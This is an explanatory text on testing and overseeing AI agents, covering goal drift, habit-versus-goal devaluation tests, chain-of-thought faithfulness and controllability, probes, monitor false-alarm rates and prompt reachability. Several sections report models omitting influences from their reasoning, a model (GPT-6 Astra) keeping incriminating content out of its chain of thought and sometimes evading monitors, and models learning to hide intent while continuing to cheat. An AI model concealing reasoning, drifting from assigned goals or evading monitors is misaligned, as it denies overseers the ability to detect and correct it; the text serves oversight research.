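It is harder to tell whether the agent had a habit. It still jumped over obstacles in levels it had never seen, so it wasn't repeating a fixed sequence of movements. It may have been pursuing the end of the level as a goal, or it may have been responding to each screen in whichever way had earned reward before. Moving the coin doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. A tester would have to make the end of the level worthless and see whether the agent still ran there, which is awkward because nobody can tell the agent that the end has lost its value. An agent built on a language model takes its goal in words, so a tester can change the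 goal with a new instruction.

### How much of its ability an agent uses

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how far a model uses its abilities for the goal in its prompt. Poor results alone can't show this, since a model may be trying hard at something it is bad at. They therefore scored each model as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

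A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one task, the model had three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high, and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but the readings were noisy, with a typical error of 10%. The researchers also tested each model on measuring alone, and used the results to simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured that well when building. Two blocks picked at random come to 15 cm on average. If a model's simulated towers average 17 cm and its actual towers average 16 cm, it scores (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5.

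The researchers ran eight models in spring 2025, and most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only a step in a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block more than once, then went on with only one measurement of each. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they stayed well below what it could do.

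A low score is useful to know about, but it isn't a sign of habit. Training may have taught the model to keep its answers short, for example, which would compete with careful measuring. A high score doesn't rule out habit either. A model that had learned to take ten readings of everything would build excellent towers, and might keep taking ten readings after the user had stopped caring about height. The researchers found this ambiguity in a second measure, the number of readings a model takes before it settles on an answer. Some weaker models got stuck repeating the same output, so a high count could mean that a model was persistent or that it was caught in a loop.

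### Goal drift

An agent may also start with the right goal and later drift from it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, gave them the goal of either maximising profit or minimising the emissions of the companies they invested in. No investment served both goals. Emails and news stories then pushed the agent towards the other goal without ordering it to switch. The drift score is the fall in the share of the budget that the agent spends on its assigned goal. If it spends 80% when left alone and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2.

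When the prompt only stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was emissions. Adding a reminder that this was the agent's only goal sharply reduced the drift.

That reminder was not enough when the agent had to change course. In another version, the prompt told the agent to pursue profit for a while as a means to an end, and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 steps. Across the models, failing to sell the old shares was more common than buying the wrong ones.

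Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause. They replaced the profit-seeking phase with one long filler message, which put the same distance between the agent and its instructions, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

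If the explanation is right, the agent's own record acts rather like a cue. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with newer models. Apart from minor fluctuations, every model except GPT-4o mini kept to the profit goal through 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then gave each model a 30-step history in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and let it continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash carried on drifting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned on usually identified the correct goal but still struggled to get back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently held to the goal. So if an operator hands a failing job and its history to a better model, that model may continue the drift. The risk seems to depend on the job, since the effect differed between share trading and a simulated emergency-room queue.

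Menon and colleagues' goal-reversal test comes closest to outcome devaluation. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to cutting emissions and watched ten more steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, although Sonnet usually did with reasoning turned on.

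The models that failed may not have formed a habit in 15 steps. The new goal replaced the old one at the top of a long context without any announcement, and Menon and colleagues can't tell whether these models missed it or put more weight on what they had been doing. The test also gives the agent a different goal, whereas devaluation makes one outcome worthless and leaves the agent's other aims alone.

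In either case, the model's weights stayed the same. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, suggest a simple test for where a change in behaviour is stored, which is to start a new conversation with nothing carried over. If the change disappears, it was in the context, and an overseer can remove it by restarting the agent with a clean history. A change that remains is in the weights, so removing it requires retraining or editing the model.

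### Looking inside the agent

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B find its way through small mazes drawn in text. In some mazes a locked door blocked the route, and the model fetched the key every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. The key also drew 75% of the moves that took the model off the best route. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress from text about games. This looks like a habit in the everyday sense, but the researchers hadn't trained the response themselves, so they couldn't compare the effects of short and long training.

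They also trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. About 70 to 75% of the squares in the reconstructed maps were correct. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. Many apparent lapses could therefore have come from the model heading for the right goal with a mistaken idea of where the goal was, which the moves alone would not have shown.

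Schulz and Scheuber propose a full devaluation experiment on a trained agent, as part of a larger argument about when a machine can stand in for a psychiatric patient. Experimenters would train two identical copies of an agent, one briefly and one at length, by rewarding particular responses to particular cues. They would then make one outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling both copies that it no longer has value. Finally, they would test both copies without feedback. The proposed experiment has no results yet.

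If an agent kept responding for the worthless outcome, the two explanations from the human research would still be open. Schulz and Scheuber work out what each predicts:

| Test | If goal-directed control is weak | If habit is too strong |
|---|---|---|
| Brief and long training | The agent keeps responding after either | The agent keeps responding only after long training |
| Asking which response earns which outcome | It knows this poorly | It knows this well |
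| Silencing the internal path from cue to response | It still keeps responding | It stops responding for the worthless outcome |

The first two tests rely on behaviour, and Schulz and Scheuber think behaviour alone can't show whether a system acts from habit or for a goal. Devaluation tasks are simple, so an agent can arrive at the same answers in many different ways. A language model's training text also includes descriptions of habits, so the model may keep responding after long training because that is what textbooks describe. Silencing the path avoids this problem because it changes the network but not the text the agent is given.

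Silencing may be hard, though, because experimenters must be able to tell the agent's habit and planning components apart. When Arghal and colleagues altered their model's activity in the middle of a maze, editing a single layer did not change its choices, but editing all layers at once did.

An overseer who only needs the agent to stop doesn't need this experiment, but the right way to fix the agent depends on the cause of its behavior. Better information may be enough for an agent that doesn't know what its actions lead to, but not for one that knows and carries on anyway.

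### Habits on purpose

Some developers want agents to have habits. *Making Agents More Consistent* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), a preprint from the company Pheo, proposes turning work that an agent does repeatedly into fixed scripts. A component called a guard reads each request. If the request matches a script, the script runs. Otherwise, a language model handles it from scratch.

The test used questions that the system had to translate into database queries. Four language models each answered 42 questions three times. The most consistent model gave three identical answers to 26 of the questions, and the other models did so for 11 to 13. The scripted system handled each of 456 requests in exactly the same way all five times. That consistency would be useful to an auditor, provided the system is doing the right thing.

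The guard was usually right when it accepted a reworded question. Weber and Taneja reworded 40 questions, and the guard accepted 39 and got one of those wrong, an error rate of 2.6%. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 13%. The mistake was on a question about resolved "product-category support tickets". The guard chose the right script but searched for a category called "product-category" instead of "product", so the system reported 0 tickets when the answer was 19. Weber and Taneja also wrote 80 borderline questions, of which the guard accepted 50 and got 13 of those wrong, or 26%. Because these questions were deliberately awkward, the 26% is not an estimate of the error rate in ordinary use.

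The main safety check could not have caught 11 of the 13 errors. It compares the steps a script takes with the steps the language model would have taken, but not the values used in those steps. Searching for the wrong category takes the same steps as searching for the right one. Because the system is so consistent, it will repeat the mistake whenever the same question comes up.

Weber and Taneja also propose a check borrowed from outcome devaluation. The system would occasionally simulate a situation in which a script's objective had become worthless and see whether the script stopped. They haven't reported any results from this check. A fixed script has no representation of its purpose, so it can't stop by itself, and the check would test the guard that decides when the script runs. Suppose a script counts open support tickets every night for a manager who has since left the company. Only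 the guard or a person can retire it, and a guard that checks only the wording of the request will keep letting it run.

### Running the test

An overseer can run a basic devaluation test on an agent without access to its weights. For the agent that reformats files, it would go like this:

1. Write down the action and the outcome it is supposed to serve. Here the action is reformatting, and the outcome is that the user's files end up tidy.
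2. Check that the agent reliably reformats files under normal conditions, and that it can correctly say what reformatting achieves.
3. Make the outcome worthless without mentioning the action. "Another program will overwrite all formatting tonight" does this. "Don't reformat" would test whether the agent follows instructions.
4. Give a second copy of the agent the same job and a message of similar length that leaves the outcome valuable.
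5. Ask a third copy, which takes no further part, what will happen to the formatting. If it gets this wrong, the message needs rewriting.
6. Run the first two copies many times without commenting on their work, and compare how often each reformats a file, paying most attention to the first few opportunities.
7. Repeat the test in a new conversation and again late in a long job, to see whether the agent's history makes a difference.

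If the agent reformats files in 19 of 20 ordinary runs and 18 of 20 runs after the message, the message has made little or no difference. If it reformats them in only 2 of the 20 runs after the message, it was probably reformatting to get the result.

A test can wrongly indicate that a system is acting from habit. The most common reason may be that the outcome still has some value to the system. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn that poor devaluation leads researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Tidy files, for example, might still be useful to the coding agent because they are easier to edit. Unclear instructions can also produce a false result. GPT-5-mini had trouble sticking to its goal in the trading simulation until Menon and colleagues specified that "the entire budget" included shares it already held. The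 coding agent may also have missed the message or, like the model in the maze, have an inaccurate representation of its surroundings.

The test can also miss a habit. If the agent stops reformatting but also stops fixing bugs, the message has probably disrupted the whole job. If the tester complains after the first reformatted file, the agent may stop because of the complaint. It may also recognise the set-up as a test and behave as it thinks the tester expects. An agent that passes in a new conversation may still fail at step 200 of a long job, when its context is full of files it has already reformatted.

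## Monitoring what a trained system is doing

A devaluation test takes dozens of runs, but an overseer usually has one job in progress and has to judge it by what they can observe. They can watch the agent's actions and may also be able to read its chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes before it answers or acts. If they have access to the network, they can also record its internal activity, the numbers it computes to produce each token.

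A chain of thought reads like an explanation of what the agent is doing, but it may not be an accurate one. People explain their own behaviour just as fluently, and psychologists have tested how accurate those explanations are.

### People's explanations of their own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one study, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone said no.

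In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions such as "name a detergent". Students who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such cues, learning the pairs raised the share of target answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

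Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions by working out what would plausibly have caused their behaviour. In one of their studies, people read a passage from a novel about a drunken mother whose baby drowns. Of the readers whose version described the baby's messy crib, 86% said the description increased the emotional impact, but removing it made no detectable difference. Readers who had not seen the description predicted almost the same effect that the others reported, so reading it seems to have given people no special knowledge of how it affected them.

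The two psychologists conceded that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also conceded that some shoppers may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking silly, and that others may have been right that something else mattered more. Their studies did not rule out that people could sometimes report accurately, for instance if someone interrupted them mid-decision and asked.

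In 1978, Smith and Miller objected that the claim was unfalsifiable and that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. Their reanalysis of one study found clear evidence that people did have access to their mental processes. They also complained that Nisbett and Wilson defined causes in a way that made it impossible for participants to identify them. An experimenter can compare many shoppers and many arrangements of stockings, while each shopper sees only one arrangement. Smith and Miller wanted researchers to ask when people have access to their mental processes, rather than whether they do.

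*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related point that the stocking study asks about the causes of a decision, while introspection might still reveal the process of deciding. A shopper could accurately describe comparing the textures without knowing that position had affected which pair they chose. The broad claim therefore remains disputed. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) observed that no research programme was then continuing the original work, despite its fame. But an overseer needs only the narrower finding that a sincere and sensible explanation can leave out something that changed the outcome.

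### What each kind of monitoring offers

An AI system gives its overseer more to go on than a shopper's answer to an interviewer. The three sources of evidence have different weaknesses:

| What the overseer watches | What it shows | What it can miss | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Which files the agent changed and which commands it ran | Why it did so, and whether a failure was deliberate | Logging, and a person or model to read the logs |
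| Chain of thought | Plans and reasons, sometimes before the agent acts | Influences and steps that the model does not write down | Access to the text, more of it to read, and restraint in training |
| Internal activity | Information that may not appear in the text | Anything the overseer has no reliable way to recognise | Access to the network, labelled examples and specialist work |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares automated monitors with different access to a model's actions and chain of thought. Its tests suggest that a monitor can often flag highly destructive actions without seeing any reasoning. But if a model does badly on a test, its actions alone may not show whether it lacked the ability or underperformed on purpose. In OpenAI's general tests, monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions. In its sabotage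 tests, however, monitors with access to the actions did much better than those that saw only the chain of thought. Overseers should therefore use both kinds of evidence when they are available.

### Whether the reasoning mentions what moved the answer

Researchers test a chain of thought much as Nisbett and Wilson tested shoppers. They add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "I keep coming back to C", and see whether the answer changes. If it does, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) reviews earlier work, which had found by 2025 that models can omit information that influenced their answers even without an incentive to conceal it.

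*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The hint appeared in the reasoning in 87.9% of these cases but in the final answer in only 32.9%. It appeared in the reasoning but not the answer in 55.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. A user who sees only the answer would therefore see no sign of the influence about two times in three, and an overseer who can also read the reasoning would see no sign of it about one time in eight.

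Those figures depend on what counts as a mention. The study looked for keywords, so it would count a model that wrote "the user keeps coming back to C, but I should check for myself" and then found independent grounds for C. The hint may still have tipped the choice. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses a stricter standard, under which the reasoning has to treat the hint as a reason for the answer, so a hint that the model mentions only to question or dismiss doesn't count. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) similarly has a judge label each hint as unmentioned, mentioned or influential. By either standard, the 87.9% is the share of cases in which an overseer could find the hint, rather than the share in which the model admitted relying on it.

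These experiments are also easier than ordinary monitoring, because the researchers know what they are looking for. An overseer reading about a deleted test doesn't know whether the cause was an error message, an earlier instruction or a comment in the code. If the answer matters enough, the overseer can rerun the job without the suspected cause, as the researchers do.

### Whether a model can control its reasoning

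A model can leave out an influence without anything like an intention to hide it. Deliberate concealment is a further danger, and it requires the model to control what it writes while it reasons, an ability researchers call chain-of-thought controllability. Researchers can't easily observe a model hiding a harmful plan of its own, so they measure whether it can follow instructions about its reasoning.

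The main test, CoT-Control, contains over 13,000 tasks. Each takes a problem from an existing benchmark in science, general knowledge, tool use or programming and adds one instruction about the model's reasoning. The model may have to avoid a relevant word, use only lowercase letters or add a given word to every sentence, while still solving the problem. The model's score is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction.

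OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4% on controlling their chains of thought. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so misunderstanding does not explain the low scores. The accompanying paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, finds that the same models follow instructions better in their final answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time with instructions about its reasoning, such as avoiding the word "chromosome" while working on a genetics problem.

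Larger models had somewhat more control, though the gain shrank among the largest. Longer reasoning, harder problems and further reinforcement learning all reduced it. The score of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, fell more than tenfold during that training. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised control slightly. The researchers also used a program to search for prompts that would increase control, but those prompts worked poorly on new kinds of instruction.

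Models' control over their reasoning may not stay low. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026), in a research note for the evaluation organisation METR, fine-tuned four open models on just 240 examples of reasoning that obeyed instructions. Their average score on CoT-Control rose from 2.9% to 8.8%, although the training examples came from a different test. Before the training, one model wrote that it ought to reason in French but didn't, and afterwards it did. Developers are unlikely to train for this on purpose, but such a quick improvement suggests that ordinary training could raise control by accident. Scores for OpenAI's models had already risen from 2.6% for GPT-5 to 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2. Nishimura-Gasparian had not yet tested whether the extra control made the fine-tuned models harder to monitor.

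### The pull of the first word

In October 2026 Van Deventer and colleagues traced part of the difficulty to how models begin their reasoning. With no instruction about its reasoning, Qwen3-32B gave the word "Okay" a 99.89% probability of coming first. When it was told to reason in a way that usually required a different opening, such as in capitals or in Spanish, the probability was still 99.40%. The instructions made openings that followed them more likely, but the combined probability of those openings averaged below 0.25% in every test. When a rule applied from the first word, about 98% or more of failures broke it at that word.

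The researchers then wrote the first few words for the model in the required style, and found that even one token could make it much more likely to continue that way. They also banned "Okay" and "Alright" as opening words, which raised Qwen3-32B's average compliance from 0.078 to 0.254 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding an example of compliant reasoning to the prompt raised it to 0.490.

The model may be like James's absent-minded man undressing for dinner: a familiar beginning sets off a familiar sequence, and the model keeps following it even though the instruction is still in its context. Van Deventer and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. The likeness is weaker for instructions to leave something out, which matter more for concealment. Starting the reasoning for the model made little difference to whether it could avoid a particular word. Across twelve models, those that were better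 at adding text or changing its style tended, if anything, to be worse at leaving things out.

A low average score can therefore be falsely reassuring. A model may fail because it can't avoid opening with "Okay", yet still be able to insert a false justification in the middle of its reasoning. Assessors should ask for separate scores on leaving things out. On one set of physics problems, models that were better at leaving things out were harder to monitor, while those better at adding text or changing style were easier. Other tests gave mixed results, and with only twelve models the pattern is only descriptive.

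### Why an overseer benefits from weak control

Suppose an agent plans something forbidden in 1 job out of 100, and the plan shows in its reasoning 90% of the time. In 10,000 jobs there are 100 forbidden plans, and 10 of them don't show in the reasoning. If the reasoning in all 9,900 innocent jobs also looks clean, the chance that a clean-looking job contains a forbidden plan is 10 in 9,910, or about 0.1%, down from 1% before the overseer read the reasoning.

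Suppose the agent can keep its plans out of the text, and does so 90% of the time. Then 90 of the forbidden plans look clean, and the chance that clean-looking reasoning hides a forbidden plan is 90 in 9,990, or about 0.9%, barely below the 1% the overseer started with. The reasoning may look the same in both cases, but it is informative only if the agent could not easily have made it look clean. This is why OpenAI described its models' poor control over their reasoning as good news. As with the thermostat, this limitation leaves more control to the person outside the system.

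Weak control doesn't protect against the omissions in the hint experiments, which need no concealment, or against a model that can do the harmful part of a job without writing anything down. Developers can also destroy the benefit through training. OpenAI found in earlier work that another language model could effectively flag cheating by reading a reasoning model's chain of thought. But if training strongly penalised what the monitor flagged, the reasoning model could learn to hide its intent and keep cheating. A developer who wants to keep this source of evidence has to avoid training the model to make its reasoning look good.

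### Less to read in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor is less able to detect what Astra is doing. According to OpenAI, Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers pushed the model to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

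Longer chains of thought are harder for a model to control, so OpenAI compared models at similar lengths. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the CoT-Control instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Astra's control also rose during reinforcement learning, whereas earlier models' control fell. Anyone relying on the older finding that reasoning models can't control their reasoning should check that it holds for the model they use.

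In tests with no pressure to hide, most of the decrease came from Astra writing shorter reasoning that left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. The gap mostly closed when its reasoning was longer, but it remained in a few tests. In some of these, the experimenters had influenced Astra's answer, and Astra gave a justification that appeared independent of that influence, much as the students did when they explained why they had said "Tide". OpenAI also found that Astra could do far more than earlier models when none of them could reason in text.

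OpenAI also reports some reassuring results. It found no sign that Astra could conceal the reasoning needed for a hard task inside unrelated text. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its own coding tasks with both models, and its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But that monitor reads the chain of thought as well as the actions, and in OpenAI's other tests, monitors that read both generally did worse on Astra. The fall in flags could therefore come from better behaviour, from the monitor missing more, or both, and the comparison can't show which.

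OpenAI is still investigating the cause. It is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the content of the reasoning during training, and quite confident that changes to the network's design did not cause the differences in control. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were nevertheless alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers more than once. They feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until models reasoned in a form that people could not read. OpenAI says that if later models show similar declines, it would probably soon be much less confident that its present monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

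### Probes of internal activity

If a model stops writing its reasoning down, an overseer may look for it in the network with a probe, as Arghal and colleagues did in their maze experiment. To build a simple probe, researchers label examples, such as passages where the model is about to delete a file and passages where it isn't. For each one, they record the activity at a chosen layer as a list of numbers, *x*. Training then finds a list of weights, *w*, and a constant, *b*, so that *w*·*x* + *b* tends to be high for one kind of example and low for the other. The formula 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*w*·*x* + *b*)</sup>) turns that score into a probability.

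Suppose the activity is just two numbers, (2, −1), the weights are (1.5, 0.5) and the constant is −1. The score is 3 − 0.5 − 1, or 1.5, which gives a probability of about 82%. A real layer produces thousands of numbers, but this calculation still takes very little computation compared with running the model, so a simple probe can check every step once somebody has built it.

Building a good one is harder. The maze probes got at least a quarter of the squares wrong, either because they decoded the model's map incorrectly or because the map itself was wrong. An overseer looking at a single odd move couldn't tell which.

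A probe also detects whatever separates its training examples, which may not be what its builder intended. If all the examples of deception came from role-play, the probe may detect role-play. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present, and the model might not be using it. To find out, researchers have to alter the activity and see whether the behaviour changes. They also have no obvious way to collect labelled examples of a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet. OpenAI lists monitoring of internal activity among the alternatives it is investigating. Customers who reach a model only through a company's website or programming interface usually can't monitor its internal activity.

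### How many alarms are real

Even when a monitor catches nearly all harmful actions, nearly all of its alarms can be false. Suppose an agent takes 1,000,000 actions, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. The monitor detects 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

The monitor catches 95 of the 100 harmful actions. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless actions, which is 9,999 false alarms, so only about 0.94% of its 10,094 alarms are real. A person checking them would review more than 100 alarms for each harmful action found, and might well stop paying attention before finding one.

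Reducing false alarms would help far more than perfect detection, which would add only five real alarms. Half the alarms would be real if the monitor wrongly flagged only about 1 in 10,500 harmless actions. A second monitor could recheck everything the first one flags. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain. In practice their mistakes are likely to overlap, because both would tend to flag harmless actions that look dangerous, such as a clean-up script that deletes hundreds of files.

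The same monitor would look excellent in a test where half the actions were harmful, because 99% of its alarms would be real. An assessor therefore needs the false-alarm rate on ordinary work and an estimate of how rare harmful actions are there.

OpenAI's published figures show how much the number of flags depends on a monitor's threshold. In the 54,218 replayed tasks, a 1% false-alarm rate would have produced about 540 serious flags even if Astra had done nothing wrong. The monitor raised 34, so its false-alarm rate at that level must be far lower. But it also gave 13.62% of the tasks a less serious flag. At that rate, a million tasks would produce about 136,000 of these flags, far more than a team could read closely. OpenAI now applies the monitor to all of Astra's tool use by outside customers, at what it calls "significant compute cost".

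SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's earlier monitor for its internal coding agents reviewed tens of millions of jobs in five months, after the agents had acted. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. OpenAI says the monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. This is good evidence that the monitor catches what people notice, but it doesn't show how much misbehaviour both missed. An overseer can estimate how much a monitor misses by planting harmful actions in a safe copy of the system and counting how many the monitor flags, though the result will apply only to actions similar to the planted ones.

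## Measuring what instructions can make a system do

When a monitor correctly flags a problem, the easiest response is usually to type an instruction. Whether that works depends on what instructions can still make the system do from its current state. Engineers ask the same question about an aircraft before they design its controls, and they answer it with control theory, the mathematics of using the available inputs to bring a system to a desired state.

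If a heater can warm a well-insulated room by up to 12 degrees in an hour but can't cool it, a room that starts at 10 degrees can be brought to any temperature from 10 to 22 within the hour. That range is the reachable set from 10 degrees. The reachable set from 18 degrees is 18 to 30. The controllable set for these two starting points is the range that both sets share, 18 to 22. The owner can promise a guest 20 degrees without knowing which of the two temperatures the room is at, but can't promise 12.

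### A conversation as a control system

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, apply these ideas to conversations with AI models. They treat the model as a closed box, so a tester doesn't need its weights. Suppose a user wants a sentence of a particular length, from 1 to 10 words. The test has three ingredients:

- The state, *x<sub>t</sub>*, is the text at turn *t*. The starting point, *x*<sub>0</sub>, is whatever came before the user's request, and each later state is the model's latest reply.
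- The input, *u<sub>t</sub>*, is what the user adds at turn *t*, chosen from a set of permitted inputs, *U*.
- The readout, *h*, turns a reply into a measurement, *y<sub>t</sub>* = *h*(*x<sub>t</sub>*). Here it counts the words.

The model itself is a function, φ, that produces each reply from everything before it:

*x<sub>t</sub>* = φ(*x*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>0</sub>; *u*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, …, *u*<sub>0</sub>).

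The reachable set from *x*<sub>0</sub> contains every measurement that some sequence of permitted inputs can produce by turn *t*:

*R*(*x*<sub>0</sub>, *U*, *t*) = {*y* : some *u*<sub>0</sub>, …, *u*<sub>*t*−1</sub> in *U* give *y<sub>t</sub>* = *y*}.

The controllable set contains the measurements that are reachable from every starting point. This is a strict standard, so Cheng and colleagues allow some exceptions. If μ(*y*) is the share of starting points from which *y* is reachable, the α-controllable set contains every *y* for which μ(*y*) is at least 1 − α. With α = 0.1, a sentence length is in this set if the user can get it from at least 90% of starting points.

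All of this depends on which feature of the output is measured. A user may control the length of a sentence without controlling its tone, which fits Wu's view that people control particular features of an action.

### Searching for a prompt that works

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, had earlier studied a much simpler output, the next token. They took snippets of Wikipedia text and had a program search for a short prompt to put before each one so that a chosen token became the model's most likely continuation. With prompts of up to 10 tokens, the program succeeded over 97% of the time when the target was the token that actually followed in the Wikipedia text, and at least 85% of the time when the target was among the 75 tokens that each model already ranked as most likely.

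The program also made some of the least likely tokens the most likely, using prompts of no more than four tokens. So an overseer can't assume that no prompt will produce an output just because the model rarely produces it. When the researchers drew target tokens evenly from the whole range of likelihood, the program succeeded with 46% of them on one model, Falcon-7b.

That 46% is a minimum, since a failed search doesn't prove that no suitable prompt exists. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey, explains that successful prompts give a lower bound on the reachable set and theory can supply an upper bound. Bhargava and colleagues proved an upper bound for a single self-attention layer, the part of the network where tokens exchange information. If the fixed text moves the layer's output too far from the target, no prompt of *k* tokens can correct it. The limit grows in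 proportion to *k*, so longer prompts can correct more. The proof doesn't cover a full language model, which has many layers.

Theoretical results can also overstate what users can make a model do. According to *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025), Soatto and colleagues proved in 2023 that under idealised assumptions a user can steer a language model to any meaning. The probability of reaching a given meaning may still be negligible.

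### Estimating the sets by sampling

Bhargava's program hunted for the one prompt that works, as an attacker might. Cheng and colleagues instead draw requests at random from a mix that the tester chooses, which is closer to ordinary use. Their procedure is:

1. Draw a starting point at random, such as an opening remark.
2. Draw *m* inputs or sequences of inputs, run a separate conversation with each, and record the measurements. The values that turn up form the estimated reachable set.
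3. Repeat this for *k* starting points.
4. Keep only the values that turned up from every starting point. These form the estimated controllable set.

The first bound gives the number of conversations needed from each starting point:

*m* ≥ max(*N*, log(δ/*N*) / log(1 − *p*)).

*N* is the number of possible measurements, *p* is the lowest probability at which a measurement counts as reachable, and δ is the accepted chance of missing one that counts. A measurement's probability depends on the mix of requests. Suppose users ask for each of the ten lengths equally often, and the model writes seven words only when asked to, and only half of those times. Seven-word sentences then appear in 5% of conversations, which is just enough to count as reachable if *p* is 0.05.

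One conversation misses a given reachable length with probability at most 1 − *p*, so *m* independent conversations all miss it with probability at most (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>. With *N* lengths to find, the chance of missing at least one is at most *N*(1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>. Setting this equal to δ and solving for *m* gives the second term of the bound. The first term is needed because finding *N* different lengths takes at least *N* conversations.

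For ten lengths, with *p* and δ both 0.05, the second term is log(0.005)/log(0.95), or 103.3, so 104 conversations are enough. Cheng and colleagues checked a similar case on a real model and found that about 40 would have been enough.

The second bound gives the number of starting points:

*k* ≥ log(εδ<sub>*C*</sub>) / log(1 − α).

Here ε is the limit on how much the estimated controllable set may wrongly include, and δ<sub>*C*</sub> is the accepted chance of exceeding that limit. A length reachable from fewer than 90% of starting points has less than a 0.9<sup>*k*</sup> chance of being reachable from all *k* in the sample, so each added starting point makes it less likely to be wrongly included. With α = 0.1 and both ε and δ<sub>*C*</sub> at 0.05, the formula gives 56.9, so the tester needs 57 starting points.

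A tester might now run 57 × 104 = 5,928 conversations and report 95% confidence. That would be badly wrong, because each of the 57 reachable sets has its own chance of missing something. The guaranteed joint confidence is

(1 − δ<sub>*C*</sub>)(1 − δ)<sup>*k*</sup> = 0.95 × 0.95<sup>57</sup>,

or about 5%. Tightening δ to 0.0009 raises the number of conversations per starting point to 182 and the total to 10,374. The joint confidence is then 0.95 × 0.9991<sup>57</sup>, or about 90%, for 75% more work. GenCtrl's software chooses δ and δ<sub>*C*</sub> automatically to keep the total as low as possible, and its authors set the joint confidence in their own experiments at 95%.

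The procedure is also stricter than the definition of the controllable set. A length that 95% of starting points can reach belongs in the set when α is 0.1, but the procedure will usually exclude it, because the chance that all 57 sampled starting points can reach it is only about 5%. Cheng and colleagues write that their estimate never leaves out anything that belongs, but this is true only of outputs that every starting point can reach. A large estimated set is therefore good evidence of control, but a small one may only reflect a few unusual starting points that can't reach outputs most others can.

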